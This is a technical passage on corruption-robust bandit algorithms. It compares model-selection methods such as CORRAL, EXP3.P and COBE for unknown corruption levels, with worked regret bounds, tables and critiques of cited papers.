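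*Best of Both Worlds Model Selection* (2022), by Pacchiano, Dann and Gentile, improves on CORRAL in two ways within these limits. Its guarantees hold with high probability rather than only on average. It also achieves polylogarithmic regret in T if the environment is stochastic and one policy is better than all others by a fixed gap. It does so by regret balancing, the method behind COBE. This bound depends on the complexity of the largest set of policies, even if the best policy belongs to the smallest set, and a lower bound shows this is unavoidable.

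Pacchiano, Dann and Gentile point out that choosing among assumed corruption levels is easier than choosing among sets of policies. With corrupted stochastic rewards, no base learner can do much better than the best arm on clean rewards, so a master can compare base learners more directly than when an opponent sets the rewards.

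## Running CORRAL over a grid of assumed corruption levels

An operator who doesn't know C can run many copies of SE-WR under CORRAL, each with a different assumed corruption level. This mainly matters against a strong adversary, because BARBAR and Tsallis-INF already adapt to an unknown C when the adversary is weak.

The copies assume C = 2, 4, 8 and so on, up to the first power of two that reaches T. A run of a million rounds needs 20 copies, the last with C = 1,048,576. Higher levels are unnecessary because corruption can change a reward between 0 and 1 by at most 1 per round, so C never exceeds T.

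For any C above 1, the smallest power of two that is at least C is less than 2C. If C is 100, for example, one copy assumes 128. That copy is well-specified, meaning that its assumed level is at least the true one. If its regret bound is proportional to the square root of its assumed level, overestimating C raises the bound by at most about 41 percent. Copies with lower levels may drop the best arm and have no guarantee, while copies with higher levels are safe but more conservative than necessary.

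Agarwal and colleagues send importance-weighted rewards to the base learners, which would magnify any corruption. The copies therefore run inside the wrapper of Pacchiano and colleagues, where each copy learns from the unweighted rewards of the rounds in which it acts, so its data contain at most C units of corruption.

### The price of not knowing C

The base learner is SE-WR-Stop, the version of SE-WR that stops eliminating arms after a set number of pulls. Its regret is of order √(KCT) if it assumes the right level. CORRAL's bound for base learners with α = 1/2 was M/η + Tη + ηR², where M is the number of base learners, η is the learning rate and R is the regret of the best base learner running alone. With R² = KCT it becomes

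$$\frac M\eta+T\eta+\eta KCT.$$

If the operator knew C, the best choice would be η = √(M/(KCT)), which would give regret of order √(MKCT). Since M is only about log₂ T, this is √(KCT) up to logarithmic factors, so the grid would add little regret. But this η requires knowing C, and the grid is needed only when C is unknown.

When C is unknown, a natural choice is η = 1/√T. The first two terms are then of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, and the third is KC√T.

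For two arms and a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound for known C, √(KCT), is about 4,500 at C = 10 and 14,100 at C = 100. The bound for unknown C, KC√T, is 20,000 and 200,000, which is larger by a factor of √(KC), or about 4.5 and 14. A bound of 200,000 is uninformative for two arms with a gap of 0.2, since choosing between them at random loses only 100,000.

The operator could set η for a guessed corruption level. If the guess is 100, the three terms (with M = 1) add up to about 28,000 when C is 100 and 16,000 when C is 10. But an operator who is confident that C is at most 100 can run SE-WR alone with that level, which gives a bound of √(KT) + KC, or 1,600.

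### MS-SE-WR

Wang and colleagues call this construction MS-SE-WR, where MS stands for model selection. They analyse it with CORRAL as the master, which gives the bound KC√T derived above, and with EXP3.P as the master, which gives √(KC) T^(2/3).

EXP3.P chooses each copy with probability at least p, so its bound again adds the regret from forced choices, MTp, to the right copy's regret, which here is about √(KCT/p). With p = $T^{-1/3}$, which doesn't depend on C, the sum is of order $\sqrt{KC}\,T^{2/3}$ up to logarithmic factors. The logarithmic factor M matters in practice. With a million rounds and M = 20 copies, p is 0.01 and forced choices alone take up 20 percent of the rounds.

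The August 2024 preprint by Wang and colleagues swaps the bounds for the two master algorithms, CORRAL and EXP3.P, which contradicts the lemma it relies on. That lemma, from Pacchiano and colleagues, considers a base learner with regret c√T and unknown c, and gives bounds of c²√T with CORRAL and $c\,T^{2/3}$ with EXP3.P. Setting c = √(KC) confirms the pairing given above, which also appears in the version published in 2025.

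The table compares the bounds for two arms and a million rounds, again without constants and logarithms. It includes SE-WR with the default level √(T/K), which is about 700 here.

| Method | Bound | C = 10 | C = 100 | C = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SE-WR, C known | √(KT) + KC | 1,400 | 1,600 | 3,400 |
| SE-WR-Stop, C known | √(KCT) | 4,500 | 14,100 | 44,700 |
| SE-WR, default level | 2√(KT) while C ≤ √(T/K) | 2,800 | 2,800 | no guarantee |
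| MS-SE-WR with CORRAL | KC√T | 20,000 | 200,000 | above T |
| MS-SE-WR with EXP3.P | √(KC) T^(2/3) | 44,700 | 141,000 | 447,000 |

By these bounds, running CORRAL over the grid has no advantage over the default level. CORRAL's bound, KC√T, is below T only if C is below √T/K, and for every such C the default already gives regret of order √(KT). EXP3.P extends the range, because its bound stays below T until KC reaches $T^{2/3}$, or C = 5,000 in the example. Wang and colleagues prove that the exponents of C and T are the best possible for bounds of this product form, which a later section explains.

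In simulations with ten arms and 200,000 rounds, MS-SE-WR did better than its bounds suggest. Against the attack of Jun and colleagues with a budget of 9,000, it was the only algorithm for unknown C that still had sublinear regret, and it did so with either master. The multi-layer race and BARBAR no longer did, as expected, because they were designed for a weak adversary. Results were similar for a second set of arms with larger gaps.

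The theory doesn't explain this success. Even at the smallest nonzero budget, 3,000, both bounds are far above 200,000. At that budget, the lowest well-specified copy assumes 4,096. It would not drop even the worst arm on clean data, because 2w(n) is still 0.48 after 20,000 pulls of each arm and the largest gap is 0.45. The good results must therefore come largely from copies that assume too little corruption. These copies may do well because the cautious copies keep pulling every arm, which makes the adversary use up its budget. Clean rewards then correct the averages of copies that have not yet dropped the best arm.

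### Why C has to be under a square root

SE-WR's additive bound, √(KT) + KC, is much lower than √(KCT), but it suits CORRAL badly. Recall that a wrapped base learner that acts in a share p of the rounds contributes regret of about (1/p)U(pT), where U(s) is its regret after s turns. With U(s) = √(Ks) + KC, this is

$$\sqrt{\frac{KT}{p}}+\frac{KC}{p}.$$

The corruption term grows with 1/p, not √(1/p), because the copy can lose all of KC within a few turns and each turn corresponds to 1/p rounds. CORRAL's negative term can cancel the corruption term only if η is at most 1/(40KC ln T), so the operator again needs to know something about C. With η = 1/√T and a million rounds, this condition holds only for KC up to 1.8.

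The result of Pacchiano and colleagues needs a bound of the form c√s. To get one, note that corruption can't cost more than s in s turns, since each turn loses at most 1. Its cost is therefore at most the smaller of KC and s, and the smaller of two numbers never exceeds the square root of their product:

$$\min(KC,\,s)\le\sqrt{KCs}.$$

This has the required form with c = √(KC), and CORRAL's c² then contains C only once.

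A cruder conversion replaces the sum √(KT) + KC with the product C√(KT). Then c is C√K, and Wang and colleagues give the bounds as KC²√T with CORRAL and $C\sqrt K\,T^{2/3}$ with EXP3.P. For C = 10 in the example, the CORRAL bound rises from 20,000 to 200,000 and the EXP3.P bound from 44,700 to 141,000.

### Corruption in the master's own feedback

The master learns from the same corrupted rewards as the copies, so its estimates of how well each copy performs may be wrong. The analysis so far considers only how corruption affects the copies.

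Against a weak adversary, this increases the master's regret on clean rewards only slightly, by at most 2C, as it did for EXP3.

A strong adversary can exploit the master's rare choices just as it exploits EXP3's rare pulls. Suppose the master picks the best copy in 1 percent of 10,000 rounds, and the adversary sets the reward to 0 whenever this copy acts. With at most about 100 units of corruption, the adversary can make the master underestimate the copy's total reward by as much as 10,000. In effect, it also falsifies what the copy would have earned in the 9,900 rounds when it didn't act, and those changes don't count against its budget.

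The proof by Pacchiano and colleagues assumes uncorrupted rewards, each equal to a mean plus random noise. The master's estimates are unbiased in that setting because every base learner chooses its policy before the master draws a learner. Wang and colleagues apply this result to the regret bound of SE-WR-Stop. They have no separate step for corruption of the master's own feedback, although their adversary is strong.

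It seems possible to fill this gap at the level of rates. If 1/p never exceeds ρ for the best copy, C units of corruption shift the master's estimate of its total reward by at most ρC. CORRAL's regret bound contains the term −ρ/(40η ln T), which outweighs ρC for every C up to √T if η is of order 1/(√T log T). This choice of η raises the other terms only by logarithmic factors. For larger C, the bound KC√T exceeds T and so holds trivially.

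With EXP3.P, the minimum probability keeps ρ below $T^{1/3}$, so the shift is at most $C\,T^{1/3}$. This is less than $\sqrt{KC}\,T^{2/3}$ whenever $\sqrt{KC}\,T^{2/3} < T$.

The wrapper drops base learners whose first-step rewards fall too far behind their replays. This test would still need an allowance for corruption, because it too uses observed rewards. The constants are also far too large for a run of a million rounds. Covering C = 100 requires an η of about 0.00002, so with 20 copies the term M/η alone is about a million.

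### Linear contextual bandits

The grid can be used for any problem with an algorithm that requires C as an input. *Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (Zhao, Zhou and Gu, 2021) considers options whose mean rewards are linear in d known features. Each round brings a new and possibly infinite set of options, so an algorithm can't simply eliminate bad ones. The adversary fixes its changes for all options before the learner draws one.

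If C is known, an algorithm that widens its confidence region has regret of order Cd√T, for noise of constant size and up to logarithmic factors. Zhao and colleagues explain that the original CORRAL can't combine copies of this algorithm, because CORRAL's learning rate would depend on C. CORRAL can combine them with the wrapper of Pacchiano and colleagues, with regret of order C²d²√T. CORRAL squares C because it is outside the square root in the base learner's bound. The result also requires each round's set of options to be drawn independently from the same distribution, because the wrapper replays old policies.

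An algorithm that Zhao and colleagues designed for this problem does better. Like the multi-layer race, it chooses level ℓ with probability $2^{-\ell}$, so high levels receive little corruption. Each level combines two confidence regions. One uses the data from all rounds and allows for $2^\ell$ units of corruption, while the other uses only the level's own rounds and needs to allow for much less. The regret is of order C²d√T for any sets of options.

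For five features, C = 2 and a million rounds, the regret bounds are 10,000 if C is known, 20,000 for the multi-level algorithm and 100,000 for the grid under CORRAL. Even the multi-level algorithm has sublinear regret only if C grows more slowly than $T^{1/4}$, which is about 32 for a million rounds.

Zhao and colleagues didn't simulate the CORRAL version. They tested the multi-level algorithm against an adversary that reversed the sign of all mean rewards in the first rounds and then stopped. It did worse than unprotected algorithms when nothing was corrupted and better once C reached 180.

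The grid's poor result is partly due to its base learner. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Corruption-Robust Sparse Linear Contextual Bandits with Knapsack Constraints*, cite a later algorithm by He and colleagues with regret of order d√T + dC when C is known. The same square-root step turns this into (d + √(dC))√T, and CORRAL's bound would then be of order (d² + dC)√T. In the example, this bound is 35,000 instead of 100,000.

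### Lipschitz bandits

In a Lipschitz bandit, the arms are points in a space, such as all prices between 0 and 1, and nearby arms have similar mean rewards. The space has covering dimension d if the number of balls of radius r needed to cover it grows like $1/r^d$ as r shrinks, so an interval of prices has d = 1.

Kang, Hsieh and Lee (2023), in *Robust Lipschitz Bandits to Adversarial Corruptions*, add the usual C/n term to the confidence radius of the Zooming algorithm, which tries more arms in regions that look promising. When C is known, the regret matches a lower bound against a strong adversary. When C is unknown, they use a master algorithm to choose the corruption level that the base learner assumes, and they consider CORRAL, EXP3.P and BoB ("bandit over bandit") as masters. BoB divides the run into blocks and restarts the base learner with a newly chosen level in each.

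The table gives their bounds against a strong adversary and evaluates them for d = 1 and a million rounds, without constants and logarithms.

| Master | Bound | C = 10 | C = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, C known | $T^{\frac{d+1}{d+2}}+C^{\frac1{d+1}}T^{\frac d{d+1}}$ | 13,200 | 20,000 |
| CORRAL | $(C^{\frac1{d+1}}+1)\,T^{\frac{d+1}{d+2}}$ | 41,600 | 110,000 |
| EXP3.P | $(C^{\frac1{d+2}}+1)\,T^{\frac{d+2}{d+3}}$ | 99,800 | 178,000 |
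| BoB | $T^{\frac{d+3}{d+4}}+C^{\frac1{d+1}}T^{\frac{d+2}{d+3}}$ | 163,000 | 379,000 |

BoB's bound is the highest in both columns, but it holds with high probability, while the bounds for CORRAL and EXP3.P hold only on average.

CORRAL's bound follows from the same steps as for ordinary arms. Written as a product, the bound for known C is $C^{1/(d+2)}\,T^{(d+1)/(d+2)}$, and CORRAL raises the exponent of C from 1/(d + 2) to 1/(d + 1). Not knowing C therefore multiplies the bound by $C^{1/((d+1)(d+2))}$. For d = 1 and C = 100, this factor is only about 2.2, because the regret is already high without corruption.

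The three masters have another disadvantage that the table doesn't show. Their bounds use the covering dimension because the learner doesn't know the zooming dimension, which counts only the balls needed to cover the nearly optimal arms. With known C, the regret depends on the zooming dimension instead. For a smooth peak on an interval, the zooming dimension is 1/2 and the covering dimension is 1, so the regret without corruption falls from order $T^{2/3}$ to order $T^{3/5}$, or from 10,000 to about 4,000.

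Wang and colleagues' comparison of these results with their own is misleading because it sets d equal to the number of arms K. They conclude that the Lipschitz rates are much worse in T, but K separate arms have covering dimension 0, since K balls cover them at any radius. With d = 0, CORRAL's bound is (C + 1)√T and EXP3.P's is $(\sqrt C+1)\,T^{2/3}$, which depend on C and T in the same way as the bounds for MS-SE-WR.

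### Candidates that share one dataset

The copies in these constructions learn slowly because each one learns only from its own rounds. Wang, Li and colleagues avoid this with Shared-Grid, in which all candidates use the same data and estimates. The candidates differ only in the width of their confidence intervals, and hence in the actions they recommend. For ordinary arms, this would mean keeping one average and one pull count per arm and adding a different C/n for each candidate.

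Their problem is harder than an ordinary bandit problem. Each action earns a reward and uses up limited resources, as when an advertiser pays for each ad from a fixed budget. The adversary can falsify both the reward and the recorded resource use, and C counts the corruption in both. Each round also comes with many features, only a few of which matter.

The master, EXP4.P, is a relative of EXP3.P that chooses among actions rather than candidates. It combines the candidates' recommendations into a probability for each action. Because candidates that recommend the same action share its observed reward, the master adds regret of order √(KT log M), with no term like CORRAL's ηR².

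If the learner tries random actions at a fixed rate and fits its estimates mainly to the data from those actions, the regret is of order $T^{2/3}+C\,T^{1/3}$. If it uses all its data, the regret can be of order $\sqrt{T}+C$. Both rates omit logarithmic factors and assume that the budgets grow in proportion to $T$.

The better rate depends on a condition that partly reintroduces the starvation problem. If a candidate keeps recommending an action that the master rarely plays, the shared data contain little about that action. Wang, Li and colleagues therefore require that the number of times any candidate recommends an action be at most χ times the number of times the learner plays it, plus a constant. The regret bound contains χ as a factor.

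The master gives every action a small minimum probability, which guarantees the condition for some χ, but this minimum shrinks as T grows. Under the simulation settings of three actions and 80,000 rounds, the minimum is about 0.003 and χ is about 650, so the main term of the bound is much larger than the total reward available. The √T + C rate requires χ to stay constant as T grows, which the algorithm alone does not ensure.

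The guarantees also assume a weak adversary, which fixes its changes to all actions before the learner draws one. Under this assumption, Shared-Grid's bound explicitly accounts for corruption of the master's feedback, with separate terms for the difference between observed and clean values.

In the simulations, raising C from 0 to 4,000 increased Shared-Grid's regret by about 650, or 1.3 percent of the best achievable reward, and an unprotected algorithm's regret by about 1,280, or 2.6 percent. These figures, averaged over 20 runs, measure only the added harm from corruption. Wang, Li and colleagues acknowledge that Shared-Grid's total regret may still be higher because the master adds noticeable regret even on clean data. They did not compare Shared-Grid with separate copies under CORRAL, so the benefit of sharing data remains untested.

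## COBE: balancing base learners and discarding those that assumed too little corruption

When CORRAL runs over a grid of corruption levels, C multiplies √T in the regret bound. Wei and colleagues' master algorithm, COBE (short for "corruption-robustness through balancing and elimination"), avoids this against a weak adversary without knowing C. With copies of SE-WR as base learners, COBE's regret is of order √(KT) + KC up to logarithmic factors, the same as for SE-WR with the right C. For two arms, a million rounds and C = 100, the bound is about 1,600 for COBE and 200,000 for CORRAL, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

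### Regret balancing

COBE builds on regret balancing, which *Regret Bound Balancing and Elimination for Model Selection in Bandits and RL* (2020) combines with a rule for dropping base learners. The master needs a regret bound for each base learner that holds if the learner's assumptions are true, and it divides the rounds so that these bounds stay about equal. Suppose learner A's regret after s turns is at most 10√s and learner B's is at most 20√s. The master then gives A four times as many turns as B, because 10√(4s) = 20√s. As long as both bounds hold, neither learner can add much more regret than the other. If a learner collects less reward than its bound allows, its assumptions must be false and the master drops it.

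Earlier versions mostly chose the base learners in a fixed order. Wei and colleagues point out that this works poorly with corruption because each learner's bound must then allow for the adversary's whole budget, so COBE chooses its learners at random.

### BASIC

The core of COBE is a procedure called BASIC. It runs base learners numbered from k to k_max, where learner i assumes that the total corruption is at most $2^i$. The last learner's bound is high enough to cover any possible corruption. In each round, BASIC draws learner i with a fixed probability $\alpha_i$, follows its choice, and updates only that learner.

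A weak adversary commits before this draw, so learner i receives only about $\alpha_iC$ units of corruption, the same dilution as in the multi-layer race. For rewards between 0 and 1, a Freedman-type inequality limits the amount to $1.25\,\alpha_iC+21\log(T/\delta)$ with high probability. Learner i can therefore run with a much smaller corruption level than $2^i$:

$$\theta_i=1.25\,\alpha_i2^i+21\log(T/\delta).$$

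COBE sets $\alpha_i=2^{k-i-1}$ for every learner above k and gives the remaining probability to learner k. With k = 5 and k_max = 8, learners 6, 7 and 8 get probabilities 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16, and learner 5 gets 9/16.

| Learner | Assumed total corruption, $2^i$ | Probability, $\alpha_i$ | Expected share of that corruption, $\alpha_i2^i$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 9/16 | 18 |
| 6 | 64 | 1/4 | 16 |
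| 7 | 128 | 1/8 | 16 |
| 8 | 256 | 1/16 | 16 |

Each step up doubles the assumed corruption and halves the probability of acting, so all four learners need nearly the same tolerance. This balances their regret bounds. The example is too small for practical use, since level 8 covers a run of at most 256 rounds. At that length, with δ = 0.01, the logarithmic term is 213, about ten times the rest of $\theta_i$.

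### The test

Let $S_i$ be the total observed reward that learner i has earned in its $N_i$ turns so far, and let $\mathcal R(s,\theta)$ be its regret bound after s turns if it has received at most θ units of corruption. Dividing $S_i$ by $\alpha_i$ estimates what the learner would have earned by acting in every round at the same average reward. After each round t, BASIC compares every pair of learners with i < j. It stops if, for any pair,

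$$\frac{S_i+\mathcal R(N_i,\theta_i)}{\alpha_i}<\frac{S_j-8\bigl(\sqrt{\alpha_j\,t\,\ell}+\ell+\theta_j\bigr)}{\alpha_j},\qquad \ell=\log\frac T\delta.$$

If C is at most $2^i$, both learners are well-specified, and we can compare each side of the inequality with B, the total observed reward the best arm would have earned over all t rounds.

- Learner i trails the best arm by at most $\mathcal R(N_i,\theta_i)$ in its own turns. Adding this amount to $S_i$ and rescaling gives at least B, apart from chance.
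- Learner j cannot beat the best arm except through chance and corruption. The subtraction on the right allows for both, so the right-hand side is at most B.

The factor of 8 covers the chance errors on both sides, so with high probability the left-hand side is at least as large as the right and the test passes. If it fails, C must be larger than $2^i$ and hence larger than $2^k$, so learner k has assumed too little corruption, whichever pair failed. A failure with i above k would rule out several levels at once, but COBE raises k by only one.

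A passed test doesn't prove that learner k is well-specified. An adversary may have misled it without making its rewards low enough for the test to fail. But in that case its losses are limited too. Let i* be the least cautious learner that is well-specified. Its own guarantee keeps $S_{i^*}/\alpha_{i^*}$ close to B, and the test keeps every less cautious learner close to $S_{i^*}/\alpha_{i^*}$. Adding up the losses of all learners gives a regret of at most

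$$\sum_i\mathcal R(N_i,\theta_i)+\sqrt{\frac{t}{\alpha_{i^*}}}+\frac{\mathcal R(N_{i^*},\theta_{i^*})}{\alpha_{i^*}},$$

up to logarithmic factors. The last two terms are the price of relying on a comparison with a learner that rarely acts. They disappear if learner k is itself well-specified.

The test only detects learners that assume too little corruption. *Online Learning to Rank under Corruption* (2025), which applies the same approach to ranked lists of items, describes its elimination tests as also removing learners that assume too much. In COBE, those learners stay until the end, and only their low probabilities of being selected limit the regret they add.

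### Restarting with k + 1

COBE runs BASIC until the test fails, drops learner k, and starts BASIC again with k + 1 and fresh copies of the remaining learners. It requires a regret bound of the form

$$\mathcal R(s,\theta)=\sqrt{\beta_1s}+\beta_2\theta+\beta_3.$$

For SE-WR, $\beta_1$ is of order K log T and $\beta_2$ is of order K.

The first value of k is the smallest for which $\beta_2 \cdot 2^k$ is at least $\sqrt{\beta_1T}+\beta_2+\beta_3$. For SE-WR, the lowest assumed level is therefore about √(T/K), ignoring logarithmic factors. This is also the default level for an operator with no estimate of C. Starting lower could not improve the order of the bound, because the bound already contains √(KT).

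Starting lower would in fact make the bound worse. Since $1/\alpha_{i^*}$ is about $2^{i^*}/2^k$, and $2^{i^*}$ is less than 2C when i* is above k, the price of the comparison includes a term of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{KT}{\alpha_{i^*}}}\approx\sqrt{\frac{KTC}{2^k}}.$$

If $2^k$ were 1, this would be √(KCT), and C would again multiply T. With $2^k$ = √(T/K), the expression is the geometric mean of √(KT) and KC, so it never exceeds the larger of the two.

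The regret of one run of BASIC is then at most of order $\sqrt{\beta_1T}+\beta_2(2^k+2^{i^*})+\beta_3$, up to logarithmic factors. Once k reaches i*, the test no longer fails, so k stops rising. COBE therefore restarts at most about log₂ T times, and its total regret is, with high probability and up to logarithmic factors, of order

$$\sqrt{\beta_1T}+\beta_2(C+1)+\beta_3.$$

COBE's constants make it a poor choice for small problems. With the two arms with means of 0.9 and 0.7, a million rounds and δ = 0.01, COBE starts at a level of 4,096 and runs nine learners, even under the optimistic values $\beta_1$ = K log(T/δ), $\beta_2$ = K and $\beta_3$ = 1. If nothing is corrupted and every average equals its expected value, its regret is about 35,000, because several learners take a long time to drop the worse arm and the rest never drop it.

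Suppose an adversary has made the least cautious learner drop the better arm from the start, while the next learner always pulls that arm. The test fails only after about 900,000 rounds. By then the misled learner has lost about 90,000, compared with the 100,000 lost by choosing arms at random for the whole run. For ordinary bandits and a weak adversary, Tsallis-INF has a much better bound on the average regret. COBE's main advantage is that it also works for problems with many more options than an ordinary bandit.

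### Why CORRAL multiplies and COBE adds

In CORRAL's regret bound, the corruption term of a base learner that acts with probability p grows from KC to KC/p. In COBE, learner i acts with probability $\alpha_i$ and needs to tolerate only about $\alpha_i2^i$ units of corruption, which adds about $K\alpha_i2^i$ to its regret. Dividing this by $\alpha_i$ cancels the probability and leaves $K2^i$. For the least cautious well-specified learner, this is of order KC whenever its level is above COBE's starting level.

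CORRAL can't use this cancellation directly because it changes its probabilities in response to the rewards. If a base learner's corruption level has to be set at the start, its share of the corruption isn't yet known. COBE fixes the probabilities for a whole run of BASIC, so every learner's share is known in advance.

COBE uses the formula for each base learner's regret bound to test whether the learner has lost more than its assumed corruption level allows, and discards it if so. CORRAL only reweights its learners, using a learning rate whose best value depends on the unknown C.

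In exchange, COBE needs stronger assumptions than the original CORRAL, which works even if an opponent sets the rewards. The constants $\beta_1$, $\beta_2$ and $\beta_3$ must be valid, or the test may discard a learner that assumed enough corruption. The bounds must hold with high probability throughout the run. The same arm, or the same policy in problems with contexts, must also be best in every round on clean rewards.

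### G-COBE

COBE's bound includes a √T term even when the gap Δ is large and no rewards are corrupted. G-COBE, which Wei and colleagues designed for problems with a unique best arm, replaces that term with the smaller of 1/Δ and √T.

Better base learners alone can't achieve this, because a master may have regret of order √T/log T even if one of its base learners has zero regret. G-COBE therefore uses BASIC to find the best arm and a separate two-model step to exploit it. It starts with a guess $2^k$ for 1/Δ + C that doesn't grow like √T, and doubles the guess whenever it proves too low.

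For each guess, BASIC runs for L rounds, where L is about $(\beta_2 \cdot 2^k)^2/\beta_4$ and $\beta_4$ is a large constant multiple of the base learner's constants and a logarithm. If the guess is high enough, learner k's regret guarantee means it pulls worse arms at most $3\beta_2 \cdot 2^k/\Delta$ times. It gets at least $11\beta_2 \cdot 2^k/\Delta$ turns in the run, so the arm it pulls most often must be the best one, and G-COBE takes this arm as its candidate. BASIC uses different probabilities here than in COBE. The proof uses the new ones, although the printed pseudocode refers to COBE's weights.

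The two-model step then chooses between the candidate and a copy of COBE that may use every arm except the candidate. It proceeds in epochs and keeps an estimate $\hat\Delta$ of the gap between the two. In an epoch of planned length M, it follows the copy with probability

$$p=\frac{\beta_4}{2M\hat\Delta^2}.$$

The copy therefore gets at most about $\beta_4/(2\hat\Delta^2)$ turns per epoch, however long the epoch is. If the true gap is close to $\hat\Delta$, these turns add about $\beta_4/(2\hat\Delta)$ to the regret. An epoch ends early if the rewards show that the gap is much smaller or larger than $\hat\Delta$, and G-COBE then adjusts the estimate by a factor of 1.25. Otherwise the next epoch is at least twice as long, and the copy acts less often.

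If $\hat\Delta$ falls below its starting value, or the number of epochs exceeds 3 log² T, G-COBE returns to BASIC with a doubled guess. When L would exceed T, it runs ordinary COBE for the remaining rounds. The total regret is, up to logarithmic factors,

$$\min\Bigl\{\sqrt{\beta_4T},\,\frac{\beta_4}{\Delta}\Bigr\}+\beta_2C+\beta_4.$$

The lower bound for masters doesn't rule this out, because it relies on two base learners whose average rewards keep getting closer. In the two-model step, by contrast, the copy can't pull the candidate, so if the candidate is the best arm, the copy loses at least Δ in every turn on clean rewards.

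The gain appears only in extremely long runs. For a million rounds and δ = 0.01, $\beta_4$ is at least 28 million, so with a gap of $\Delta = 0.2$ the term $\beta_4/\Delta$ is at least 140 million.

### Linear bandits and reinforcement learning

In tabular reinforcement learning, each round is an episode of H steps. In each step the learner is in one of S states and picks one of A actions, which gives a reward and leads at random to another state. A policy assigns an action to every state and step. There are far too many policies to treat each one as an arm, so the base learner keeps a separate count n for each state and action and adds C/n to its exploration bonus. The adversary may falsify the transitions between states as well as the rewards, and C covers both. COBE's regret is then of order

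$$\sqrt{SAT}+S^2A+SAC,$$

up to logarithmic factors and powers of H. With one state and one step, this is the bound for an ordinary bandit with A arms.

G-COBE also needs a copy of COBE that can use every policy except the candidate. Removing one arm from an ordinary bandit is easy, but removing a policy is harder because it combines many choices. Wei and colleagues add a step at the start of each episode in which the learner picks a state where it may not use the candidate's action. Every other deterministic policy differs from the candidate in at least one state, so the learner can still use it by picking that state.

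The table compares COBE's bounds with earlier ones for unknown C. It shows only how the bounds depend on C and T, and gives their values for C = 100 and a million rounds. G-COBE can replace √T in the first two rows with the smaller of 1/Δ and √T.

| Problem | An earlier bound | COBE, efficient base learner | COBE, inefficient base learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear bandits with fixed actions | √T + C²: 11,000 | √T + C: 1,100 | not needed |
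| Tabular reinforcement learning | √T + C²: 11,000 | √T + C: 1,100 | not needed |
| Linear contextual bandits | √T + √(CT): 11,000 | √T + √(CT): 11,000 | √T + C: 1,100 |
| Reinforcement learning with linear features | √T + C^(1/3) T^(2/3): 47,400 | √T + √(CT): 11,000 | √T + C: 1,100 |

The earlier bound for linear bandits holds against a strong adversary, so the two results in that row are not directly comparable. In tabular reinforcement learning, the earlier algorithm's running time grows with the number of policies, so COBE improves both the bound and the running time.

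The term √(CT) is the worst case of the exact quantity, $\sqrt{T\sum_tc_t^2}$, where $c_t$ is the corruption in round t. Over a million rounds, this quantity is 10,000 if 100 rounds are completely falsified, but only 100 if the same 100 units of corruption are spread evenly over all rounds.

This term comes from the base learner. The usual method for linear contextual bandits fits the rewards by least squares and widens its confidence region to allow for corruption. Wei and colleagues give an example with one feature and no noise in which this fails even if C is known. In the first C rounds, the two available actions are 1 and −1, and the adversary reverses the sign of every reward. After that, the rewards are uncorrupted, but the actions are ε and −ε.

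Each later observation counts ε² as much as an early one, so the estimate keeps the wrong sign for another C/ε² rounds. Widening the confidence region doesn't help, because it stays centred on the wrong value. With C = 100, ε = 0.01 and a million rounds, the learner picks the wrong action until the end and loses 0.02 each round, so its total regret is about 20,000.

Wei and colleagues obtain the √T + C bound by adapting a method that limits the influence of individual observations, but they know of no efficient way to run the method. The full bound for linear contextual bandits, $d^{4.5}\sqrt T+d^4C$, also grows quickly with the number of features d. With five features, the first term alone exceeds T until T reaches about two million.

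*Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) solved the computational problem with weighted least squares, giving less weight to observations of actions about which the learner is still uncertain. Its algorithm achieves a rate of d√T + dC when C is known. By COBE's theorem, using that algorithm as the base learner should give the same rate when C is unknown and the adversary is weak.

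### Later uses and their conditions

A contextual problem can be reduced to one with fixed actions if the sets of available actions are independent draws from one distribution. *Contexts can be Cheap* (2022) uses this reduction and then runs G-COBE with phased elimination, a method for linear rewards related to arm elimination. This lowers the regret bound from order $d^{4.5}\sqrt T+d^4C$ to $d\sqrt T+d^{1.5}C$. With five features ($d=5$), $C=100$ and a million rounds ($T=10^6$), the new bound is about 6,100, while the old one exceeds $T$.

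*Mixing Makes Markovian Contexts Cheap for Linear Bandits* (Buyukkalayci, Hanna and Fragouli, 2026) extends the result to action sets that depend on the previous round's set. In each round the learner picks a vector of coefficients and plays the available action that these coefficients rank highest. Averaged over the long-run distribution of action sets, each vector corresponds to one fixed action, so phased elimination applies again. The learner passes rewards to G-COBE only after a delay, so that the action sets have time to become nearly independent of earlier ones.

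The algorithm restarts G-COBE in every epoch. The corruption across all epochs totals at most $C$, so the total regret is again of order $d\sqrt T+d^{1.5}C$. This bound doesn't depend on the gap, and ordinary COBE would achieve the same rate.

Buyukkalayci and colleagues allow the adversary to know the learner's policy and all past events, but it must choose its changes for every available action before the learner's current action is realized. The budget counts the largest change in each round, including changes to actions the learner doesn't play. They also assume that the learner's actions don't influence which actions become available later, and that the starting point's influence on later action sets decays at a geometric rate. A slower decay gives a larger regret bound.

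Their experiments don't test G-COBE. They are about choosing sensors to track a vehicle, with no adversarial corruption, and they use a different linear bandit algorithm because phased elimination was too slow.

*A Jointly Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Heteroskedastic Generalized Linear Bandits* explains why COBE doesn't fit every base learner whose regret grows linearly with C. The main term in its algorithm's regret bound adds up a separate noise level for each round, so the bound is smaller when the rewards are less noisy. COBE's theorem requires a term of the form $\sqrt{\beta_1s}$ with a fixed $\beta_1$, so applying it directly would lose this advantage. The algorithm is also designed for an adversary that sees the chosen action before corrupting the reward, whereas COBE requires the adversary to choose the corruption before the master draws a base learner.

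## What not knowing the corruption level costs against a strong adversary

Against a weak adversary, COBE and BARBAR limit the regret added by corruption to a term proportional to the corruption level C, even when C is unknown. No algorithm can do this against a strong adversary and also keep its regret near √T when rewards are clean.

### An attack that costs about as much as the clean regret

Two problems each have two arms and no noise. Arm 1 always gives a reward of 0.2 in both. Arm 2 always gives 0 in the first problem and 0.4 in the second, so the gap is 0.2 in both, but the better arm differs.

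Suppose an algorithm isn't given C and has expected regret of at most R = 1,000 on clean rewards over a million rounds. In the first problem, each pull of arm 2 adds 0.2 to the expected regret, so the algorithm pulls it at most 5,000 times on average. By Markov's inequality, it pulls arm 2 more than 10,000 times with probability at most 1/2.

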